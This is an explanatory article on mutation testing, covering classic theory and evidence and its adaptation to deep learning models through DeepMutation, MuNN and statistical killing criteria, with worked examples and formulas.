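# Mutation testing of deep learning models as a test adequacy criterion

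## Mutation testing and what changes when the program is trained

Mutation testing is a way to judge how thorough a set of software tests is. A tool makes many copies of a program, puts a small artificial fault into each, and runs the tests on the original and the copies. If the original passes and most of the faulty copies fail, there is some reason to think the tests would also catch faults that nobody planted. A faulty copy that passes every test shows a gap in the tests. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1970s for programs that people write line by line. Since 2018 researchers have been adapting it to deep learning models, whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data.

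The function below, adapted from *Lecture 2*, a page of course notes on mutation testing, returns the smaller of two numbers.

```
def smaller(a, b):
    if a < b:
        return a
    return b
```

Changing `<` to `>` in `smaller` makes it return the larger number. A test that expects `smaller(3, 3)` to return 3 misses the change, because both versions return 3. A test that expects `smaller(2, 1)` to return 1 catches it, because the changed version returns 2.

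The changed version is a mutant, and the rule that produced it (replace one comparison with another) is a mutation operator. A test set kills a mutant when at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. A second mutant has only `return b`, without the `if` and the line under it. Neither test above kills it, because `b` is the right answer both times, but `smaller(1, 2)` would. A third mutant has `<=` in place of `<`. It takes a different branch only when the two numbers are equal, and then both branches return the same value. No test can kill it because its output always matches the original's, so it is called an equivalent mutant.

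The mutation score is the share of mutants that a test set kills, usually excluding equivalent mutants. The first two tests kill one mutant of two and score 0.5. Adding `smaller(1, 2)` raises the score to 1. If the equivalent mutant were counted, no test set could score above two thirds. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so in practice scores tend to include an unknown number of mutants that no test could kill.

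The opposite problem is the trivial mutant, which almost any test input kills, such as a version of `smaller` that always returns −1. Trivial mutants raise the score of good and bad test sets alike. *Mutation Testing Advances* (Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues, 2017) explains that redundant mutants, which are killed whenever certain other mutants are killed, also inflate the score. It also lists the five mutation operators that testers commonly treat as a minimum for ordinary code. Three replace arithmetic, relational or logical symbols, one inserts absolute values, and one inserts unary operators such as a minus sign.

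A mutation score is one example of a test adequacy criterion, which is a rule or measure of how thorough a test set is. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, defines both forms. As a stopping rule, the criterion takes a program, its specification and a test set, and returns true or false. As a measurement, it returns a number between 0 and 1, which can be turned into a stopping rule by picking a threshold. The most familiar criterion is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. However, a test that calls `smaller(1, 2)` and ignores the answer still adds to coverage, even though it kills a mutant only if the mutant crashes.

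### The two assumptions

Real faults are often messier than one swapped symbol, so the score needs some argument behind it. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, gave one in which the assumptions are easy to see. Let $P$ be the program, $f$ the function it ought to compute, and $\Phi$ the set of programs close to $P$. Suppose a tester has test data $D$ with two properties:

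- $P$ gives the right answer on every input in $D$;
- every program in $\Phi$ that is not equivalent to $P$ differs from $P$ on at least one input in $D$.

Now assume that either $P$ or some program $Q$ in $\Phi$ is correct. If $Q$ were correct but not equivalent to $P$, the two would differ somewhere on $D$. They cannot, because both give the right answer everywhere on $D$. So any correct $Q$ is equivalent to $P$, and $P$ is correct.

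That argument assumes the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that programmers write nearly correct programs that need only small changes to become correct. The hypothesis does not cover a program that solves the wrong problem altogether.

The set $\Phi$ is far too large to run tests against. The second assumption, the coupling effect, lets the tester replace it with a small subset, the mutants. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that tests which uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones. This is an empirical claim for general code, but Budd and colleagues proved it for a narrow class of programs, decision tables, which are grids that match combinations of conditions to actions. They showed that tests that kill every mutant with one altered entry also distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions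 and actions. The proof requires, among other things, that no two rules lead to the same set of actions, and they found a counterexample for tables that break this requirement.

### Evidence from ordinary software

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested the claim on 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that differed only by a test that exposes the fault, and checked whether the suite with that test also killed more mutants. It did for 73% of the faults. They examined the other 95 by hand and found that stronger or additional mutation operators would have covered 32 of them. They could find no suitable operator for the remaining 63, most often because the developer had written the wrong algorithm, which no small edit resembles.

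Statement coverage was less responsive. The fault-exposing test raised coverage in 46% of the 480 pairs and the mutation score in 75%. In the 258 pairs where coverage did not move at all, the mutation score still rose 59% of the time, though by little: the extra test killed two more mutants on average. Just and colleagues also generated some 35,000 test suites automatically. Across these, the mutation score correlated with real fault detection more strongly than statement coverage did in four of the five programs, and in the fifth the difference was not significant. (Larger test sets tend to do better on every such measure, which can distort the correlations, and researchers disagree about how to allow for it.)

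Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) later provided larger-scale evidence from Google in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*. They generated almost 400,000 mutants around 1,502 high-priority bugs in the company's code. They counted a bug as coupled to a mutant if the tests that existed before the fix missed the mutant and the tests added with the fix detected it. They found such a mutant for 1,043 bugs, or 70%. The existing tests already covered the code, so a coverage report would not have revealed the gap.

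The Google figure is closer to an upper bound on bugs prevented than to an estimate of them. It means a test that finds the bug also kills a surviving mutant, but a developer who had seen that mutant in time might have killed it with a different test and still missed the bug.

All this evidence concerns mistakes that people make. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) examines code written by large language models instead. Test suites built to reach the highest available mutation score triggered only about a third of 6,066 faults, roughly the same as suites built for statement coverage. The rate is low partly because the study kept only the hardest fault for each task. Even so, the paper concludes that standard mutants do not couple with the faults language models introduce. If that is right, the link between mutants and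 real faults depends on who or what wrote the program, which matters for a trained network because its behaviour comes largely from training rather than from written code.

### When the program comes out of training

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. Training repeatedly feeds the network labelled examples and adjusts the weights slightly to move its outputs towards the labels. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), one of the first two proposals for mutation testing of deep learning, therefore describes a system with three parts: the training data, the training program that defines the layers and runs the training, and the trained weights that result.

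Faults can enter at each of these points. People mislabel images, collect the same image twice, or lose part of the data. In the training program, a developer can forget an activation function, delete a layer, or set a poor learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights). Nobody writes the weights by hand, so human mistakes affect them only through the data or the program, but a tool can alter the weights of a trained model directly. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) call a fault put into the data or training program a pre-training mutation and a fault put into the trained model a post-training mutation. "Pre-training" here means before training and is unrelated to the "pre-training" of language models.

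In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) argue that neither classical assumption carries over easily. The "programmer" that produced the weights is an optimisation routine, which does not make human slips. It will never duplicate a layer halfway through training, yet some post-training operators duplicate layers. It is also hard to define a "nearly right" model. A model with no errors on its training data has probably overfitted, meaning that it has memorised the examples instead of learning a pattern that generalises, and even a perfect score on fresh test data does not guarantee the behaviour its makers wanted. The coupling assumption is hard to apply because nobody has a clear idea of what a simple fault would be. One small training step can shift many weights at once, while noise in a few pixels may have no noticeable effect.

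They also object to mutating the data, arguing that training resembles writing a program to pass a given test suite. The labelled examples are the tests, so falsifying labels changes the test suite rather than the program. This objection seems partly about terminology. Wrong labels are a fault that occurs in real systems, and a tester has good reason to ask whether a test set would expose a model trained on them.

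A more practical difficulty is that training the same program twice on the same data gives two different models. The weights usually start as random numbers. The training program also typically shuffles the examples, and their order affects the final weights because each small batch changes the weights before the next batch arrives. A developer can control both by fixing the random seed, the number from which the program derives its random choices, but the hardware can still cause differences. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that may vary from run to run, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such small differences can grow over many thousands of updates.

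The ordinary rule for killing a mutant is unreliable when the program is trained. Suppose two copies of an image classifier, trained from identical code and data, are each correct on 99% of 10,000 test images. Each copy gets 100 images wrong, but probably not the same 100. Any image that the first copy gets right and the second gets wrong would "kill" the second copy, although nobody has put a fault into it.

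The standard measure of a deep learning model is its accuracy on a test set, but accuracy does not measure how good the test set is. If a test set of handwritten digits contains no 7 with a bar through it, a model that cannot read crossed sevens will score as well as one that can, perhaps 99%. Ma and colleagues give this kind of gap as their reason for wanting a separate measure of test data. They also point to adversarial inputs, where an alteration too slight for the human eye makes a model give a wrong answer.

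### Neuron coverage and surprise coverage

The main rivals to mutation scores take their cue from statement coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates above a chosen threshold. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the test set and $t$ the threshold, then

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{some } x \in T \text{ gives } n \text{ an output above } t\}|}{|N|}.$$

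A test set that pushes 800 of 1,000 neurons over the threshold $t$ at least once has a neuron coverage of 0.8. The calculation needs no labels or retraining. Neuron coverage has the same weakness as statement coverage, since a neuron counts as covered whether or not the network's answer was correct. The result also depends heavily on $t$. With a low threshold, a modest number of ordinary inputs may activate nearly every neuron.

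Surprise coverage compares test inputs with the training data. For each test input, the tester records the outputs of a chosen set of neurons and computes how far this pattern lies from the patterns that the training examples produce. One version calculates the input's surprise by dividing the distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class by the distance from that example to the nearest one of any other class. The tester then divides the range from zero to a chosen upper limit into equal intervals, and surprise coverage is the share of intervals that contain at least one test input. A test set of near-copies of the training data fills only the lowest intervals, while one that also includes increasingly unfamiliar inputs fills many. These inputs need not be realistic, since an image of pure static can fill an interval as well as a badly lit photograph can.

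## DeepMutation's faults in data, code and weights

Ma and colleagues' DeepMutation score depends on whether the model's answers are right, unlike neuron coverage and surprise coverage. A test set scores high by containing inputs that the original model classifies correctly but deliberately damaged versions of it misclassify.

The tool therefore begins by discarding every test input that the original model misclassifies. It can then make mutants with two kinds of operator. Its eight source-level operators change the training data or the training program, so each mutant has to be trained separately. Its eight model-level operators change the trained model directly, so those mutants need no further training.

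### Faults in the data and the training program

Five of the source-level operators change the data. Ma and colleagues applied them in their experiments to 1% of the training set, which is 600 images for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Data repetition duplicates the chosen images, label error gives them wrong labels, data missing deletes them, and noise perturbation changes some of their pixels at random. Data shuffle changes only the order of the images. Each operator has a global form, which draws on the whole training set, and a local form, which changes only one kind of data, such as images of the digit 7.

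Most of these faults imitate the common mistakes already mentioned, such as wrong labels and duplicate images, and snow or dust can add noise to a camera's pictures. Data shuffle is harder to justify because no order of the data is the correct one, although developers pay little attention to the order and it affects the weights. Many training programs reshuffle the data anyway, in which case the mutant is just the original model trained a second time.

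The other three operators change the training program. Ordinary Python mutation tools work badly here because even a slight edit can crash the training or produce a model that is visibly poor after a few passes through the data. DeepMutation's operators change the list of layers instead. Layer removal deletes a layer, layer addition inserts one, and activation function removal deletes the activation functions of one layer. Layer removal works only on layers whose input and output have the same shape, since otherwise the neighbouring layers would no longer fit together. It also favours layers that can be deleted without changing the model much, such as batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers.

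### Faults in a trained model

One model-level operator works on single weights, four on neurons and three on whole layers. A small example can show what the weight and neuron operators do. A neuron with incoming weights 0.5, −1 and 2 receives the inputs 4, 1 and 1, so its weighted sum is 2 − 1 + 2 = 3. If its activation function is the common ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, its output is also 3.

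- Gaussian fuzzing replaces a weight with a random number drawn from a normal distribution centred on the old value. The tester chooses the standard deviation. If 0.5 becomes 0.6, the output rises to 3.4.
- Weight shuffling reorders the neuron's incoming weights. In the order −1, 2, 0.5 they give a sum of −1.5, and the output drops to 0.
- Neuron effect blocking sets the outgoing weights to zero. The neuron still computes 3, but the number goes nowhere.
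- Neuron activation inverse flips the sign of the sum before the activation function. Here 3 becomes −3 and the output is 0, while a neuron whose sum was −3 would now output 3.
- Neuron switch exchanges two neurons in the same layer, so that each one's output goes where the other's used to go.

DeepMutation has three layer operators. Layer deactivation cancels a layer's effect, and layer addition inserts a layer, which may be a copy of the one before it. Both need a layer whose input and output have the same shape, so they can't be applied to some networks. Activation function removal removes a layer's nonlinear step, so that layer and the next can together compute only what a single layer could.

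Layer operators make large changes to a model, so they are likely to produce trivial mutants. For this reason, *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (2026) leaves out operators such as layer removal when it generates mutants with DeepMutation. It uses only fuzzing, shuffling, blocking and activation inverse, at the default setting of 1% of neurons.

Shen, Wan and Chen published MuNN, the other early tool, in the same year. Its five operators all change trained models. Two delete neurons, one from the input layer and one from the hidden layers. The other three change weights, activation functions and biases (constants that neurons add to their weighted sums). Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, compared the two toolkits and found that they overlap. Changing a weight is much like Gaussian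 fuzzing, and deleting a neuron is a version of blocking it. Only the changes to biases and activation functions are unique to MuNN.

Shen and colleagues tried MuNN's operators on two MNIST models. They deleted between 1 and 20 neurons, and changed weights and biases in 20 settings that varied the number altered and the size of the change. They ran each mutant ten times and measured how far accuracy fell. They set no threshold, as Jahangirova and Tonella point out, for how large a fall kills a mutant, so MuNN has no mutation score.

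### Recurrent networks and two filters

DeepMutation++, which Hu, Ma and colleagues presented in 2019, drops the source-level operators, keeps the eight model-level ones and adds nine for recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as the words of a film review, one step at a time. It carries a set of numbers called the state from each step to the next, and components called gates control how much of the old state it keeps and how much of the new input it adds. The nine operators act on weights, states or gates, as Ahmed and colleagues explain. For example, they add random noise to these values, reduce their precision, or reset the state partway through a sequence. The tester can choose which gate to change, such as the forget gate in an LSTM, a widely used recurrent design, where that gate controls how much of the old state is kept.

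Some of these operators are static and change the stored weights once, before the model processes any input. The dynamic ones interfere at a chosen step during processing. A tester can use them to find the part of a review or recording where the model is easiest to disrupt.

DeepMutation++ also filters out mutants that are too badly damaged, using two limits described in *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023). A mutant must keep at least 90% of the original model's accuracy, so if the original is right on 97% of images, the mutant must be right on at least 87.3%. Then, for each test set, the tool removes any mutant killed by more than 20% of the inputs. DeepMutation already used a 20% limit.

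For an accurate model, the first filter is usually stricter. A mutant that is right on 87.3% of images gets only 12.7% wrong, well under the 20% limit. The second filter matters when the test set is small or lopsided. If most of a test set consists of 7s and a mutant can no longer read 7s, the filter discards the mutant that this test set is best at exposing. Neither filter removes equivalent mutants, since a mutant that behaves exactly like the original passes both.

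### Three ways to count a kill

Ma and colleagues rejected the ordinary mutation score because a large test set would kill nearly every mutant. Suppose a mutant misclassifies 1% of the digit images that the original model classifies correctly, with the errors spread evenly over the ten classes. The probability that a random set of 500 such images includes at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, which is over 99%.

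DeepMutation instead checks each class of a mutant separately. A test set kills the class "7" of a mutant if it contains a 7 that the original model classifies correctly and the mutant does not. With 50 images of each digit, the chance of killing any one class of the mutant above is about 39%, so the same 500 images kill about four of its ten classes, and a better test set can still score higher.

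Abbasishahkoo and colleagues set these two formulas beside a third, which Humbatova and colleagues used in 2021 to score mutants from DeepMutation++. It starts from the killing score of an input, which is the share of mutants that give a different answer from the original on that input, and averages this over the test set. Let $N$ be the original model, $M$ the set of mutants, $T$ the test set, $C$ the set of classes and $y_t$ the correct label of input $t$. Then

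$$\text{any-input score} = \frac{|\{m \in M : \text{some } t \in T \text{ has } N(t) = y_t \neq m(t)\}|}{|M|}$$

$$\text{class score} = \frac{|\{(m, c) \in M \times C : \text{some } t \in T \text{ has } N(t) = y_t = c \neq m(t)\}|}{|M| \times |C|}$$

$$\text{average score} = \frac{|\{(m, t) \in M \times T : N(t) \neq m(t)\}|}{|M| \times |T|}$$

The same paper gives an example with four digit images, whose correct labels are 3, 5, 3 and 7. The original model classifies all four correctly. One mutant misclassifies the first two, and another misclassifies all four. Both mutants misclassify at least one image, so the any-input score is 1. The first mutant's errors cover two classes (3 and 5) and the second's cover three (3, 5 and 7), so the class score is (2 + 3)/(2 × 10) = 0.25. The average score is six changed answers out of eight, or 0.75.

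Taking images away makes it easier to see what each formula rewards.

| Images in the test set | Any-input score | Class score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 3, 7 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3, 5 (the first two) | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 3 (the first) | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |

One sufficiently hard image is enough to get a high any-input score, and the rest add nothing. The class score depends on the variety of labels. These four images could not score above 0.3 on it, whatever the mutants did, because they include only three of the ten digits, and the second 3 adds nothing. The class score also doesn't measure variety within a class, so a thousand different 7s may score no higher than one.

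The average score is higher when a larger share of the test images are hard. In the example, dropping the two images that only one mutant misclassifies raises it from 0.75 to 1. Adding a test can therefore lower the score even though the larger set exposes everything the smaller one did, which is odd for an adequacy criterion. A score near 1 also requires mutants that fail on almost every input, which makes them trivial. The 20% limit would have removed both mutants in the example. In practice the scores are low, and Humbatova and colleagues obtained between 0.059 and 0.33 for whole test sets.

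A mutation score means little unless its author says which of the three formulas it uses. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues argue that only experiments can show which one tracks faults best.

### The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Ma and colleagues tested DeepMutation on three image classifiers. Models A and B classify MNIST digits. Model A is LeNet-5, a small, early design with 107,786 trainable parameters and a test accuracy of 97.0%. Model B has 694,402 parameters and a test accuracy of 98.7%. Model C has about 1.15 million parameters and classifies photographs from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats and airplanes. Its accuracy is 97.1% on the training images but only 78.3% on the test images.

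Nobody knows the true quality of a test set, so DeepMutation built pairs in which one set should be better. The balanced set drew evenly on all ten classes, while a lopsided set of the same size took about 80% of its images from one randomly chosen class. DeepMutation built these pairs with 5,000 training images and again with 1,000 test images, repeating each draw five times. It made 20 mutants with each data operator, 50 with each weight or neuron operator, and up to 20 or 50 with the layer operators, depending on where the model's structure allowed them. To make training repeatable, it fixed the random seeds and trained the source-level mutants on a single processor thread.

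Experiments like this are slow even though half the operators require no training. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed and Makedonski, 2026) cites a later experiment with nearly 5,000 DeepMutation mutants, each run on 10,000 test inputs, that took about three weeks on a high-performance server.

The balanced set got the higher class score in every pair of settings. It also got the higher average error rate, which is the share of wrong answers over all mutants and inputs. On inputs that the original model classifies correctly, this rate equals the average score above.

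| Model and images | Source-level mutants: balanced | Source-level mutants: lopsided | Model-level mutants: balanced | Model-level mutants: lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 5,000 training | 2.43% | 0.13% | 4.55% | 4.30% |
| A, 1,000 test | 0.23% | 0.17% | 4.38% | 4.06% |
| B, 5,000 training | 0.49% | 0.28% | 1.67% | 1.56% |
| B, 1,000 test | 0.66% | 0.21% | 1.55% | 1.47% |
| C, 5,000 training | 3.84% | 2.99% | 9.11% | 7.34% |
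| C, 1,000 test | 17.20% | 13.44% | 11.48% | 9.00% |

The class score was very likely to favour the balanced set, whether or not that set would find more real faults, because the formula counts classes. A lopsided set of 1,000 images has only about 22 from each of the nine underrepresented classes, compared with 100 in a balanced set.

The error rates are harder to interpret, because nothing in their calculation favours balanced sets. If the favoured class really is random, lopsided sets should average about the same error rate as balanced ones in the long run, since every class is equally likely to dominate. With only five draws, however, easy classes may have come up more often. The 20% limit may also have lowered the average on lopsided sets, because a mutant that does badly on the favoured class can exceed the limit and be excluded.

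On model C, 1,000 test images produced a far higher error rate than 5,000 training images. Ma and colleagues explain kills in terms of the decision boundary, where a small change in the input switches the model from one class to another. A slight shift of the boundary changes the answer only for inputs close to it. Model C has fitted its training images closely, so most of them probably lie far from the boundary, while it gets many of the unseen images right by a narrow margin. However, some of the kills behind the 17.20% may have nothing to do with the injected faults, because retraining an unmutated model that is right only 78% of the time would also change many answers.

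DeepMutation then split the test images by class and ran each class against the model-level mutants. On model A, the 3s killed their class in 62.5% of the mutants, the lowest share of any digit, and the 8s did so in 97%. The paper concluded that the test set's 3s were weak and that developers should add better ones. But a low figure can also mean that the model recognizes 3s robustly enough to withstand moderate damage. Model B's results suggest this explanation, because almost the same 3s killed their class in 74% of its mutants, the fourth-highest share, while the 0s fell to 16%. The figures for all ten digits give model A a class score of about 85% and model B about 56%, on nearly identical images. The score depends on the model as well as the test set, so a tester cannot carry it over from one model to another.

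DeepMutation++ instead tested whether an input's killing score shows how fragile the model is on that input. Its *Robustness Analysis* used 200 mutants each of an LSTM and a GRU (a similar recurrent design), both trained to judge whether film reviews are positive. It then attacked the original models with a standard method that changes the input slightly in each round to push the model towards a wrong answer. For the LSTM, the attack succeeded after an average of 1.18 rounds on the 100 inputs with the highest killing scores and 16.38 rounds on the 100 with the lowest.

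This supports the decision-boundary account and is good evidence that killing scores identify borderline inputs. If a slight change to the weights flips the model's answer on an input, a slight change to the input tends to flip it too. A test set of borderline inputs could still miss a fault that ruins the model's answers elsewhere, such as on a whole kind of image that the training data left out.

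### What counts as the program under test

In ordinary mutation testing, the tool changes the program but not the tests. Panichella and Liem argue that in deep learning it is unclear which parts are the program and which are the tests. They treat the training data as one test suite and the separate test data, on which the developer runs the finished model, as another.

Their objection to falsified labels therefore extends to all five data operators. The program operators are ambiguous because the code a data scientist writes may count as the program, or only as a specification from which a training library produces the real program, the trained model. Only the model-level operators clearly change the thing under test.

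But those operators don't imitate mistakes made by either a developer or the optimisation routine. One partial exception is the DeepMutation++ operator that cuts the precision of the weights, which resembles what engineers do on purpose to fit a model onto a phone. On Panichella and Liem's reading, DeepMutation is therefore open to two criticisms, that its more realistic operators alter the tests and that the operators that clearly alter the program are unrealistic.

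They doubt even the realism of the data operators, which mostly imitate mechanical slips such as noise or reordered data. The more serious mistakes in collecting data may not be small. If a company trains a hiring model on biased records, the model may discriminate even though no single record looks wrong, and no small edit to the data would reproduce the problem.

Other researchers separate the program from the tests differently. *Exploring the Fundamentals of Mutations in Deep Neural Networks* notes that the literature contradicts itself on which parts of a machine learning system a tester may mutate, and compares developing a model to formal methods, in which developers refine a specification step by step into a program. A tester can make considerable progress without settling this question. Panichella and Liem first ask researchers to state what they treat as the program and what as the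 tests, which is easy to do. Usually, the tester needs to evaluate the held-out test set and can mutate everything that produced the model.

They also suggest that black-box testing, which ignores the inside of the model, may make more sense than mutation testing, because a mutation score depends on the model and machine learning teams tend to replace models outright instead of editing them. A test set that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for its successor. They add that a low score is hard to act on. A programmer can quickly write the missing test for an ordinary program, but a new test image has to be a realistic picture of something the system might encounter.

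### The reply and the evidence it needs

Ma and colleagues anticipated the complaint about realism, stating that their operators are meant to measure the quality of test data, not to simulate human faults directly. They apply this disclaimer to all sixteen operators, although they introduce several of the source-level ones as imitations of developers' mistakes. Panichella and Liem accept part of this argument, agreeing that people do not cause every fault in a deep learning system.

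The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Technicians can check smoke detectors with a spray that is not smoke because someone has established that detectors that respond to the spray also respond to smoke. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use model-level operators themselves because these need much less computation, but they likewise require a mutation score to predict how well a test set detects faults, however artificial the mutants are.

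To show this, a researcher needs many test sets and a list of a model's faults found without using the mutants. Among test sets of equal size, which rule out size as the explanation, those with higher mutation scores should expose more of the faults. The relationship should also hold for models of different designs, since the results for models A and B differed so much on almost the same images. And if mutation testing is to justify its extra computation, the score should predict faults better than surprise coverage or other measures that need no mutants.

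A list of a trained network's faults is hard to get. In ordinary software, the developer's fix shows where a fault was, but a trained network has no faulty line. Its wrong answers are easy to count, but a hundred of them may share one cause, so a test set that produces many failures may have exposed only one fault. DeepMutation's experiments compared balanced test sets with unbalanced ones and used no independently identified faults. Ma and colleagues left the comparison between their mutants and human faults to future work.

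## Retraining the same network to decide when a mutant is killed

DeepMutation compares one trained original with one trained copy of each mutant. If the mutant is less accurate, the injected fault may be the cause, but so may an unlucky training run. Ma and colleagues fixed the random seeds, which makes the comparison repeatable but doesn't show whether another seed would have reversed the result. Jahangirova and Tonella proposed training the original and the mutant many times each and comparing the two groups. Under this rule, called statistical killing, a mutant is killed only if the groups differ by more than retraining alone would plausibly explain.

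### How much accuracy varies without a fault

Pham, Qian and colleagues, in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained unmutated networks 16 times each with the same data and settings. The copies of the small network LeNet1 ranged in accuracy from 87.8% to 98.6%. Four of the 16 copies of LeNet-5, the design that DeepMutation used as its model A, stayed below 20%, while the best reached 99.0%. A tester who trained a good copy first and a bad one second would have seen a large drop in accuracy that no fault had caused.

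Fixing the seeds reduced the variation but did not remove it. Sixteen copies of a larger image classifier, trained with every seed fixed and on the same kind of graphics card, still ranged in accuracy from 77.3% to 80.2%. Their accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, which is a problem for DeepMutation's class score, which counts kills class by class.

Many networks vary less than the extremes that Pham and colleagues found. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained each network 100 times, changing only the seed. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a 20-layer network varied by up to 1.18 points, and that of a 56-layer network by up to 3.19 points. The 56-layer network had a standard deviation of 0.61 points. If its accuracy followed a normal distribution, a rule that kills any mutant scoring at least one point below the original would kill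 about 12% of fault-free retrained copies of this network.

### The criterion step by step

Jahangirova and Tonella's procedure works as follows:

1. Pool the training and test data and draw $n$ random splits, each with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train the original system on each split, which gives $n$ instances.
3. Make $n$ instances of the mutant. For a pre-training mutation, this means changing the data or program and training again on each split. For a post-training mutation, it means changing each of the $n$ trained originals.
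4. Measure the accuracy of every instance on the test part of its split. For a system that predicts a number, such as a steering angle, compare the outputs themselves.
5. Test whether the difference between the two groups is statistically significant.
6. Check that the difference is also large enough to matter.

In step 5 they fit a generalised linear model, a form of regression, that predicts accuracy only from whether the instance is a mutant. The model yields a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference in accuracy at least this large if the mutation had no effect. When accuracy is normally distributed, this amounts to a two-sample t-test.

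Step 6 uses Cohen's $d$, which expresses the difference in units of the variation between runs. Let $\bar a_N$ and $\bar a_M$ be the mean accuracies of the original and the mutant, and $s_N$ and $s_M$ their standard deviations. With $n$ runs of each,

$$d = \frac{\bar a_N - \bar a_M}{\sqrt{(s_N^2 + s_M^2)/2}}, \qquad t = d\sqrt{n/2}.$$

By convention, a $d$ below 0.2 is negligible, 0.2 to 0.5 is small, 0.5 to 0.8 is medium, and anything higher is large. Jahangirova and Tonella count a mutant as killed if $p < 0.05$ and $d \geq 0.2$.

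They used 20 runs for mutations that involve no random choice, such as deleting a particular layer. Other mutations, such as deleting a random tenth of the images, produce a different mutant each time. For these, they applied the mutation five times to each of five splits, for 25 runs.

### A worked example

Suppose five copies of a digit classifier reach accuracies of 98.9, 99.1, 99.0, 98.8 and 99.2%, and five copies of a mutant reach 98.7, 99.0, 98.9, 98.6 and 99.1%. The means are 99.00 and 98.86, and the standard deviations are 0.158 and 0.207. The effect size is 0.14/0.184, or about 0.76, well above 0.2. But $t$ is only about 1.2, below the 2.31 needed for significance with five runs of each. The p-value is about 0.26, so the mutant survives.

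Now suppose 20 runs of each give the same means and standard deviations. The effect size is still 0.76, but $t$ doubles to about 2.4, which is above the new cutoff of 2.02. The p-value falls to about 0.02 and the mutant counts as killed, although it still gets only 14 more images wrong in every 10,000.

Cohen's $d$ measures a drop relative to the noise of retraining. It does not measure whether the drop would matter to a user. A fault that causes a 0.14-point drop has a medium effect on this very stable classifier, but the same drop on Coakley and Gundersen's 56-layer network would be negligible relative to the noise.

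The example also shows that the minimum effect size makes little difference at these sample sizes. With 20 runs of each, a difference needs a $d$ of about 0.64 to be significant, so any mutant that passes the significance test also passes the 0.2 minimum. That minimum would start to matter only with nearly 200 runs of each, or on the steering task, where comparing individual outputs gives many more data points. *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) raised the minimum to 0.5 but kept 20 runs, which changes nothing because 0.5 is still below 0.64. *Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) still uses the 0.5 minimum, with 15 runs, where significance already requires a $d$ of about 0.75.

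A "not killed" result is less certain than a kill. Jahangirova and Tonella say that they also ensure a statistical power above 0.95, meaning that a real difference would show up as significant at least 95% of the time, though their formal definition of a kill omits this requirement. In the example, if the true effect size is 0.76, twenty runs give a power of only about 0.65, and reaching 0.95 would take about 46 runs each of the original and the mutant. For an effect size of 0.2, the smallest the definition allows, it would take about 650 runs of each. A surviving mutant may therefore be equivalent to the original, or the tester may have trained too few copies to detect the difference.

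A kill can also be a false alarm. At a 5% significance level, about one in 20 comparisons between unmutated networks will wrongly count as a kill. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) found that DeepCrime's version of the test misclassified unmutated networks as mutants in 6% of comparisons.

The choice of significance test also matters, because a linear model of this kind assumes roughly normal variation. That assumption seems acceptable for image classifiers. Coakley and Gundersen detected departures from normality in 12 of 28 sets of image results, but 10 were mild. Forecasting models departed more often and more strongly, so a rank-based test would be safer for them. *DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) used a rank-based test, the Wilcoxon test, even for images.

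Jahangirova and Tonella's model also does not account for their runs coming in pairs, with one original and one mutant for each data split. In the example, every mutant accuracy happens to be 0.1 or 0.2 points below the original in the same position. If those were matched pairs, a paired test would give a $t$ of about 5.7, above the cutoff of 2.78, and five runs would be enough to kill the mutant.

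### Which settings made useful mutants

Jahangirova and Tonella applied the criterion to 20 operators from DeepMutation and MuNN. (The count treats some variants separately, such as deleting images of one class and deleting images of any class.) They used five systems:

- MNIST-M1 is an eight-layer digit classifier with an accuracy of 99.03%.
- MNIST-M2 first learns the digits 0 to 4 and then reuses its early layers to learn 5 to 9. It is about 99% accurate on both groups.
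- CIFAR-M1 and CIFAR-M2 classify CIFAR-10 photographs with accuracies of 76.04% and 74.33%.
- The fifth system predicts the steering angle of a simulated self-driving car from camera images. It had 4,411 training and 1,103 test images.

The experiment took 23,760 mutated models, of which 16,300 needed training from scratch.

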